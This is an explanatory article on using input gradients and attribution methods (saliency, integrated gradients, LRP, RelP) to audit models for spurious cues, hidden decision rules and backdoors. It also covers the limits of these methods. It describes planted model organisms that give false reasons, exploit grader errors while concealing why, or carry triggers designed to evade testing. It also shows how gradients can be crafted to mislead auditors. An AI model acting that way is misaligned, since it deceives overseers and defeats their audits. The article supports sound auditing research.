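# Using a trained model's gradients to audit it for hidden behaviour

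## What is a model's gradient, and why would an auditor look at it?

The input gradient of a neural network is a list of derivatives, one for each number that goes into the network. Each derivative measures how fast one chosen output number would rise or fall if that input number changed slightly. Engineers compute closely related derivatives whenever they train a network. Since around 2010, researchers have also computed gradients on trained networks to find out what those networks respond to. Auditors check AI systems for faults that ordinary performance does not show. If they suspect that a model follows a rule nobody intended, or misbehaves when a certain phrase appears, they can use gradients to look for the rule or the phrase.

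### A trained network as a function

A trained network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed sequence of arithmetic, arranged in layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard form of an image classifier, which takes an image's pixel values and returns one number per class. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

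Language models have the same form, except that text must first be converted to numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers stored as one row of a learned table. A prompt of *n* tokens with *d* numbers per embedding therefore enters the network as *n* × *d* numbers. The network outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

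### The input gradient

Before taking a gradient, the auditor has to pick one output number to differentiate. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used an image classifier's logit for a single class, which is its score before conversion to a probability. They preferred the logit because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For language models that answer yes or no, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for the other, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

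Suppose a very small network takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and returns the score

s = 2a − b + 0c.

Raising *a* by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, raising *b* by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and changing *c* has no effect. The gradient is (2, −1, 0), and it is the same at every input because the score is linear. Simonyan and colleagues also start with a linear model, because the size of each weight in it shows how much its pixel matters.

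Real networks are not linear, largely because of units such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Replace the idle last term with one such unit:

s = 2a − b + 3 · ReLU(c − 5).

At the input (1, 1, 0), the unit receives −5 and outputs 0, so the score is 1 and the gradient is still (2, −1, 0). At (1, 1, 6), the unit receives 1 and outputs 1, so the score is 4 and the gradient is (2, −1, 3). The weights are the same in both cases, but small changes in *c* have no effect on the score at the first input and a larger effect than changes in *a* or *b* at the second.

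A gradient therefore describes a network at a particular input. It gives the best straight-line approximation to the score near that input, but the approximation can fail further away. At (1, 1, 0), the gradient predicts that raising *c* by 6 will not change the score, but the score rises by 3. An auditor who looked only at inputs with *c* below 5 would get a gradient of zero for *c* every time.

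### Computing it in one backward pass

Backpropagation, the algorithm that made it practical to train large networks, computes a gradient without rerunning the network for every input number. Obtaining the gradient by changing each number slightly in turn would take 150,528 extra runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a procedure in two phases. In the forward phase, the computer evaluates the function and stores the intermediate values. In the backward phase, it starts from the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the inputs. At each operation it multiplies by that operation's own derivative, and where a value reached the output by several routes, it adds their contributions. In the example at (1, 1, 6), the score includes the ReLU's output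 multiplied by 3, so the derivative of the score with respect to that output is 3. The unit is on, so the 3 passes unchanged to *c*. At (1, 1, 0) the unit is off and its own derivative is 0, so the derivative for *c* is 0. The same backward phase also gives the derivatives for *a* and *b*, which are 2 and −1.

Baydin and colleagues report that computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. A textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), gives a figure of often four to five times. The number of inputs hardly affects this ratio. In one timing test on a function of 50 variables, estimating the gradient by nudging the variables took about 29 times as long as a single evaluation, while the backward method took about twice as long. The backward method uses more memory, because the computer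 must keep the intermediate values until the backward phase has used them.

Training uses the same algorithm to differentiate the network's error with respect to its weights. The error is the gap between what the network produced and what it should have produced, and each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces it. An auditor keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input, to learn how the finished model responds when the input changes. One backward pass can compute both gradients, as Baydin and colleagues point out.

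With text, the input gradient has *d* derivatives for each token. Ferrando and colleagues give a common summary, the length of each token's vector of derivatives, which measures sensitivity with one number per token. Unlike a pixel, a token cannot be changed slightly, and a small step away from its embedding usually does not land on another token's embedding. The gradient therefore describes how a language model responds to small changes in the embeddings that usually do not correspond to any change in the text.

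### Three kinds of hidden behaviour

A hidden behaviour is something a model does, or a rule it follows, that ordinary testing and the model's own answers do not reveal. Three kinds come up often in research on gradients, and they pose different problems for an auditor.

The most common hidden behaviour is probably reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that correlated with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Without anyone intending it, the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using that hospital's rate of the disease.

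Testing a model on more data like its training data may not expose a hidden behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons were in the other two. The network could classify these images equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It had learned to use position, and its performance dropped to chance only when the experimenters moved the shapes.

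In other cases the model follows a hidden decision rule on ordinary inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained language models to answer yes or no about a description with ten fields, where between one and four of the fields determined the answer. They also trained some of the models to give a false reason. In one illustration, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70, but cites the user's authorisation and trust score as its reason. An auditor can see the behaviour in every answer but doesn't know the rule behind it. Unlike spurious cues, the deciding fields may be relevant to the task.

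A backdoor has no visible effect until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built a road-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. The misreading is called the payload. The backdoors in their road-sign experiments reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. They deliberately kept the loss small because their imagined attacker knows that the customer will test the network and reject it if it does badly. Language models can have backdoors too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes experiments with models that write gibberish after a trigger string and behave normally without it.

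The boundaries between these kinds of hidden behaviour are not sharp. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with 14 implanted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may appear only when the conversation turns to a relevant subject. These have no fixed trigger, but an auditor who never raises the subject is as unlikely to see them as if they did.

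### The auditor's two questions

An auditor can use gradients to investigate what an output depended on, and whether an input they have not yet seen would change the model's behaviour.

To ask what a model's output depends on, an auditor needs an input to start from. Ordinary inputs are enough for finding spurious cues and hidden decision rules, because both affect the output on those inputs. If the pneumonia classifier relies on the metal token, for example, its score should be sensitive to the pixels there. The method is poorly suited to backdoors. If *c* in the ReLU example is the strength of a trigger, the derivative with respect to *c* is zero on every clean input, so the auditor learns nothing about the trigger. A triggered input would make the gradient informative again, but by then somebody has already found the trigger.

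To search for an unseen input, the auditor changes an input slightly in the direction the gradient gives for raising a suspected payload's score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues used the same derivative both to measure sensitivity and to search. One backward pass on a given photograph showed which pixels the class score was most sensitive to. They also started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it to raise a class score, which produced pictures the network scored highly as that class. Such a search can fail for the same reason as before. Starting from (1, 1, 0), following the gradient increases *a* and decreases *b* but never changes *c*. A large network has many units, and few triggers will be as completely switched off as this one, so experiments are needed to find out whether enough slope remains to follow.

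Gradients have the greatest advantage over plain testing when an auditor is searching for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that modern systems have too many possible inputs to cover, so testers guess which ones are relevant and miss backdoors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. The advantage is smaller when the auditor wants to know which tokens an answer depends on. The auditor can delete one token, run the model again and measure how much the answer's probability changes, without using a gradient. This takes one run per token, while the gradient takes a single backward pass for all of them, so the gradient mainly saves computation.

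### Why researchers plant the behaviour

An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour in a real model can't tell from that result alone whether the model has none or the method missed it. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for study.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) recommends testing auditors on a model with a deliberately implanted objective, because a known objective supplies clear criteria for judging an auditor's answer. The company invented 52 errors in the system that grades the model's responses, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the model about them. It trained the model to exploit only 47 of these errors, to test whether the model would also exploit the other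 five, and it did. It also trained the model never to admit why it behaved this way. Sheshadri and colleagues added similar training because their first models often disclosed the implanted behaviour when asked, which made the audit too easy. The 720 models that Zhong and colleagues trained allow finer scoring, because the experimenters know exactly which fields decide each verdict and can check a gradient field by field.

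Tests on planted behaviours are less realistic. Zhong and colleagues worked with neatly labelled fields and a small model of two billion parameters. They argue that failures still count, because a method that cannot recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to recover a messier one. That seems right, but a method that recovers the simple rule may still miss the messier one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviours were easier to detect in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on demonstrations, so a detection rate depends partly on how the behaviour was planted.

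### What access a gradient requires

Whether an auditor can compute gradients depends on the access the developer allows. Casper and colleagues describe levels of access with terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients. They also describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Gradient methods work under that arrangement, so a developer does not have to hand over the weights.

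Few outside auditors have access to a model's gradients. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often have only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes access to model internals as highly limited. How much this hampers audits is in dispute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that the value of deeper access depends on the task. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The levels of access they studied ranged from outputs through logits to hidden-layer activations but did not include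 gradients, so the value of gradients has to be measured separately.

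## How does a gradient become a statement about what an output depended on?

A gradient measures how an output would respond to small changes in the input. An auditor often wants to know how much each part of the input contributed to the output the model actually gave, which is slightly different. An attribution scores each part of the input by that contribution. Researchers have derived attributions from gradients in many ways, and most of these methods fix a fault in a simpler one.

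### From sensitivity to contribution

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by

max over colour channels of |∂S/∂x|,

where S is the logit of the chosen class and x is the pixel's value in one channel. Drawn as an image, these scores form a saliency map. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those that need to change least to change the class score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map does not separate pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it.

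A large derivative does not mean that an input contributed much. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar does far more good in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives these contributions. The method is called gradient times input:

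xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

The products add up to the output in this model, but they may not in a network with ReLUs and added constants. In the earlier example, s = 2a − b + 3 · ReLU(c − 5), the products at the input (1, 1, 6) are 2, −1 and 18. They sum to 19, but the score is 4. The constant −5 inside the ReLU lowers the score by 15, and the method does not attribute that amount to any input.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also means that an input of zero always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if 0 stands for black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. It adds that sharp edges in such a map may come from the photograph, even where the gradient has none.

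### Averaging gradients over several inputs

Gradient maps of photographs usually look noisy, with high scores on pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input *n* times and averages the gradients:

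(1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + noise.

The clearest maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye, and a clearer map is not necessarily more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies a source of noise that averaging does not remove. Some of the noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients at inputs that could not be real images.

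SmoothGrad also stays close to the original input, and the slope that matters may be further away. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x an attribution of 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.3 would hardly help, because fewer than one in a thousand noisy copies of x would fall below 1, where the output changes with x.

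Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, requires the user to choose a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′).

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline:

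Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It also removes the mismatch in the three-input network. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the attributions at (1, 1, 6) are 2, −1 and 3, which sum to the score of 4.

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points, and up to 1,000 for a translation model, so the method takes many times as much computation as a single gradient. Users can check the approximation using completeness. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in score, the approximation needs more points.

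The result depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 gives x an attribution of 0, because the output is already 1 there, and a baseline of −1 gives it an attribution of 2. Changing the baseline can even change the sign. In the three-input network, a baseline of (0, 0, 8) gives *c* an attribution of −6, because the score falls by 6 as *c* goes from 8 to 6. Both attributions for *c* are correct, because it raised the score compared with 0 and lowered it compared with 8. An auditor's report of an attribution is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

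Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. A black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball, because any pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero. An auditor can instead average the attributions over several baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged attributions sum to the input's score minus the average baseline score, but the auditor still has to choose the baselines.

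The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one everywhere on that path after the baseline. Another method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They and others have proved that certain reasonable-sounding axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

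### Changing the backward pass

Another group of methods uses only the original input and changes how the backward pass treats each layer. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, was an early attempt to get cleaner pictures. Ordinary backpropagation sends a derivative down through a ReLU if the unit was on. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition:

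signal sent down = signal received, if the unit was on and the signal is positive; otherwise 0.

This removes the influence of units that lower the score, and the resulting images are much sharper. But the result is no longer the gradient of the network's output, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and it can conceal a real dependence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

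At (3, 1), a small increase in x₂ lowers the output by the same amount. The signal that reaches the unit for x₂ is negative, so Guided Backpropagation discards it and gives x₂ a score of zero. An auditor looking for a feature that suppresses a warning could therefore miss it.

Guided Backpropagation also responds weakly to the choice of class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that its maps for the two animals were nearly identical. Their own method takes the gradient further up the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. The activations in that layer form a stack of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score over the positions in its grid, and then adds up the weighted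 maps:

wₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ,

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ).

The final ReLU keeps only regions that support the class. The maps separate the cat from the dog, but they are coarse. In VGG, a widely used image classifier, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A small cue such as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays might fill only a cell or two. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also enlarge the map and multiply it by the Guided Backpropagation image. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows fine detail within the right region, but it still omits the negative signals that Guided Backpropagation discards.

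Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, scores individual inputs and keeps negative contributions. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score itself, which they call the relevance of the output. They divide it among the units in the layer below in proportion to what each unit fed in, and repeat this down to the input:

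Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, wᵢₖ is the weight from *i* to unit *k* in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance already assigned to *k*. The total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation, so the input scores add up to the output.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by conservation and leave open how to achieve it, so many rules count as LRP. The choice of rule can change the relevances a great deal. In the three-input network at (1, 1, 6), the unit ReLU(c − 5) has a relevance of 3, and the formula above passes all of it to *c*. A common variant, ε-LRP, includes the constant −5 in the denominator, along with a tiny number ε that prevents division by zero. The share of *c* becomes 6/(6 − 5) = 6, so its relevance becomes 18.

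Gradient times input gives the same result, and Ancona and colleagues proved that it always agrees with ε-LRP when a network's only non-linear units are ReLUs. ε-LRP therefore gives 0 in the saturation example, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as a way to overcome saturation. The methods differ for other activation functions because backpropagation multiplies by the slope f′(z) of the function at its input z, while ε-LRP multiplies by the ratio f(z)/z.

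### Which output to explain

All these formulas begin with an output number *S*, and a different *S* can give a different attribution. Suppose a model's logit for "yes" is 3*u* + *v* and its logit for "no" is 3*u* − *v*. Only *v* affects which answer the model favours, because *u* cancels out of the logit difference, which is 2*v* and has the gradient (0, 2). The gradient of the "yes" logit alone is (3, 1), which makes *u* look like the more important input. An auditor who asks why a model said yes rather than no should therefore use the logit difference as *S*.

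The logarithm of an answer's probability is another common choice. When there are only two possible answers, its gradient is

∇ log p(yes) = (1 − p(yes)) · ∇(S_yes − S_no),

so it ranks the inputs in the same order as the logit difference. The factor in front shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.99 the gradient is one hundredth of the gradient of the logit difference, so an auditor who averages log-probability gradients over many prompts gives little weight to the most confident answers. With more than two possible answers, the gradient becomes an average of the chosen answer's logit differences with all the answers, weighted by their probabilities:

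∇ log p_c = Σₖ pₖ · ∇(S_c − Sₖ).

For a language model, this compares the chosen token mainly with the high-probability alternatives. It suits an auditor who wants to know why the model produced a token but has no particular alternative in mind.

Researchers sometimes apply the same attribution method to different outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to probabilities, including the probability of each word in a translation. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, applied it to the logit of the highest-scoring class. These two choices can produce different maps for the same model, image and baseline.

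### From embeddings to one score per token

For text, each token *t* has an embedding eₜ and a gradient gₜ, both with *d* numbers, which the auditor reduces to a single score. One option is the length of the gradient:

‖gₜ‖ = √(Σⱼ gₜⱼ²).

The other is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

eₜ · gₜ = Σⱼ eₜⱼgₜⱼ.

The length of a token's gradient vector depends only on the gradient and is never negative. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses the dot product of the gradient and the token's input vector, which is gradient times input summed over the token's numbers. The sign of the dot product shows whether the token raised or lowered the score.

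The gradient's length and its dot product with the embedding can rank tokens differently. Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (0, 5), while token B has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 1). By length, A scores 5 and B about 1.4, but by dot product, A scores 0 and B scores 3. The output is very sensitive to A's embedding, but only in a direction where that embedding has no component. Replacing A with another word might therefore change the output a lot, whereas shrinking A's embedding slightly towards zero would not. This makes length the better guide to where a substitution might have an effect, while the dot product is closer to a measure of what the current token contributed.

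Integrated gradients works the same way for text. It multiplies the average gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and a baseline embedding, then sums the products over the *d* numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No token has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. With this baseline, they found that a model that classified questions by type relied on a spurious cue, treating the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

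### Why transformers need altered rules

Ali and colleagues show that two standard components of transformers, the architecture modern language models use, prevent gradient times input from adding up to the output.

Layer normalisation can hide how much an output depends on a vector of activations. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides the result by the standard deviation, so doubling the whole vector doesn't change the result. The dot product of a vector and its gradient estimates the effect of scaling the vector, so across a normalisation layer it is close to zero however much the output depends on the vector. For example, normalisation turns (3, 1), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, into (1, −1). It does the same to (6, 2) and to any other pair whose first number is larger. If the score is the first number of the result, both derivatives are zero.

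Ali and colleagues deal with this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, the divisor stays at 1, so the first number of the result becomes x₁/2 − x₂/2. The contributions are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the score of 1.

The other component is attention, which lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. An attention head computes each new vector as a weighted average,

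yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ,

where a softmax sets the weights pᵢⱼ by comparing the token at position *j* with each of the others. A token can thus affect the result in two ways, through the content it adds to the average and through its effect on the weights. The gradient mixes the two, and Ali and colleagues show that some heads can then count for too much or too little. Their remedy is again to hold something constant, in this case the weights.

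*RelP* (relevance patching; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines these two rules with others for the remaining parts of a transformer. In the table, square brackets mark what the backward pass treats as constant.

| Component | What the backward pass differentiates |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | (x − mean) / [√(variance + ε)] |
| Attention | Σᵢ xᵢ[pᵢⱼ] |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | x · [Φ(x)] |
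| Multiplicative gate | ½ · x·g(x) + ½ · [x·g(x)] |

The expressions have the same values as the originals, so the model's output stays the same and only the derivatives differ. GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of the ReLU that multiply their input by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. Holding this factor constant makes the slope f(x)/x, as in ε-LRP. For GELU at x = −1, the true slope is about −0.08 and the RelP value is about 0.16, so the two have opposite signs.

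A gate multiplies two signals. If they are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but gradient times input credits 12 to each signal, for a total of 24. The rule for gates halves both amounts so that they sum to 12. For ordinary weighted sums, the simplest LRP rule is the same as gradient times input, and other LRP rules reduce noise or give more weight to positive contributions.

A programmer can implement the bracketed terms by instructing the software not to differentiate them, after which a normal backward pass does the rest. It produces a coefficient ρ for each activation in place of the gradient. The relevance of an activation *a* is then a · ρ. To compare two prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues multiply ρ by the difference between the activations:

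RelP score = (a_patch − a_original) · ρ.

Here *a_original* comes from the prompt under study and *a_patch* from a second prompt, for example one with two names swapped. The formula is the same as in attribution patching, except that ρ replaces the gradient. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if activations from one prompt replaced those from another. The calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every point on its line. But the user has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture. Zhong and colleagues use RelP to score the relevance of each field of a description, starting from the logit difference.

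Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, no relevance can flow back through the comparison that sets them. A token therefore gets credit for the content it passes on but not for directing attention to other tokens. If a word affected an answer only by making the model attend to a different part of the prompt, an auditor using RelP could see a score near zero for that word, even though deleting it would change the answer.

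## When does a gradient misstate what the model depends on?

A correct gradient can still mislead an auditor who wants to know, for instance, whether removing a word would change the answer. Researchers have found many ways this happens. Most of their evidence shows that a failure is possible, but is less informative about how common it is in trained models.

### Triggers that only work when complete

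Suppose a backdoor has a trigger of three tokens. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ each be 1 if that token is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and let the payload's score be

s = ReLU(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ − 2.5).

With all three tokens present, the unit receives 0.5 and the score is 0.5. If any token is missing, the unit receives −0.5 or less, so the score and all three derivatives are 0. An auditor who had two of the three tokens would learn nothing about the third from the gradient. Integrated gradients would not help either, because the unit is off along the whole line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0).

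Now replace the ReLU with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ − 2.5))).

| Trigger tokens present | ReLU score | ReLU derivative | Sigmoid score | Sigmoid derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

With no trigger token present, the sigmoid's derivative points towards the right tokens, but it is only 0.0002. In a real model, thousands of other tokens also shift the score slightly for ordinary reasons, and a slope this small would probably be hard to distinguish from their effects. With two trigger tokens in place, the derivative is about 2,000 times larger, and the third token should be easy to find. Gradients therefore help a search for the trigger to the extent that part of the trigger produces part of the payload.

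Testing without gradients has much the same problem, because inserting tokens one at a time into a clean prompt also leaves the ReLU score at 0 until the trigger is complete. No method that compares neighbouring inputs can find the trigger from within a flat region. Once the full trigger is present, though, deleting tokens can reveal a dependence that the gradient barely registers. If the sigmoid's slope is 40 instead of 4, the derivative at the complete trigger is less than one ten-millionth, yet deleting a single token takes the score from almost 1 to almost 0.

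### Logits can change without changing the answer

The gradient of a single logit can mislead even about small changes, because the model's answers do not fix its logits. Softmax computes the probability of answer *i* as

pᵢ = e^(Sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(Sₖ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves the probabilities the same at every input. The addition multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^(g(x)), which cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g can be any function, so the gradient of a single logit can be made to look like anything.

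The model from the previous section has logits 3*u* + *v* for "yes" and 3*u* − *v* for "no". Adding −3*u* + 10*w* to both, where *w* is a third input, changes them to *v* + 10*w* and −*v* + 10*w*. The gradient of the "yes" logit with respect to (*u*, *v*, *w*) changes from (3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 10). From this gradient, an auditor would report that the answer depends mainly on *w*, even though *w* has no effect on the answer.

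Subtracting one logit from the other removes the problem because *g* cancels, leaving 2*v* in both versions. The log probability also avoids the problem. Simonyan and colleagues preferred a single logit because the other scores do not affect it, but the model's answer depends on how the scores compare.

Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, they often produce sensible-looking maps. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits also contain a rough model of what each class looks like. If e^(Sᵢ) is read as an unnormalised joint probability of the image and class *i*, the gradient of the logit Sᵢ shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training some networks to match this implicit model more closely to the real images and another network to match it less closely. Closer matching gave clearer gradient maps.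 More surprisingly, these maps were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels the ordinary network could do without. A map can therefore look right because it shows what the class looks like, while revealing little about how the network tells the classes apart.

Taking a difference of logits does not prevent every distortion. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid ripple, ε · sin(*m*x), to the training loss. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. The same ripple in a logit difference would distort its gradient just as much. Averaging gradients over a distance much longer than one ripple would largely remove the distortion, which is a reason to use SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Both examples are constructed, and neither shows that ordinary training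 produces such functions, but someone who wanted to mislead an auditor could produce them on purpose.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Averaging gradients over a long path can also misstate what the model depends on. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some of the questions people use them to answer.

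The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, as before, means that the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, then each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that switches features on in different orders and averages the effects.

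The theorem also assumes that, whatever the model does near the input, the class of possible models includes some that behave the same way there and follow a range of piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. Finally, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about.

An example with one input *x* shows the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 2, and compare three models:

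f₁(x) = 1, f₂(x) = |x − 1|, f₃(x) = 2 − |x − 1|.

Three models each have the same score at the baseline, x = 0, as at x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 0 for all of them. But near x = 2 the first model is flat, the second rises and the third falls, and the attribution can't show which is which. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any two local behaviours can be given the same attribution, of any value, by bending the function somewhere between the neighbourhood and the baseline.

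They state the result in the language of statistical tests. An auditor sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the model has a certain local behaviour. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, and specificity is the probability of clearing the least favourable model that does not. For every complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

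A rule guaranteed to catch 90% of real dependences can guarantee to clear no more than 10% of models without one. These two guaranteed rates can add up to at most 1, and tossing a coin reaches that limit with 0.5 for each.

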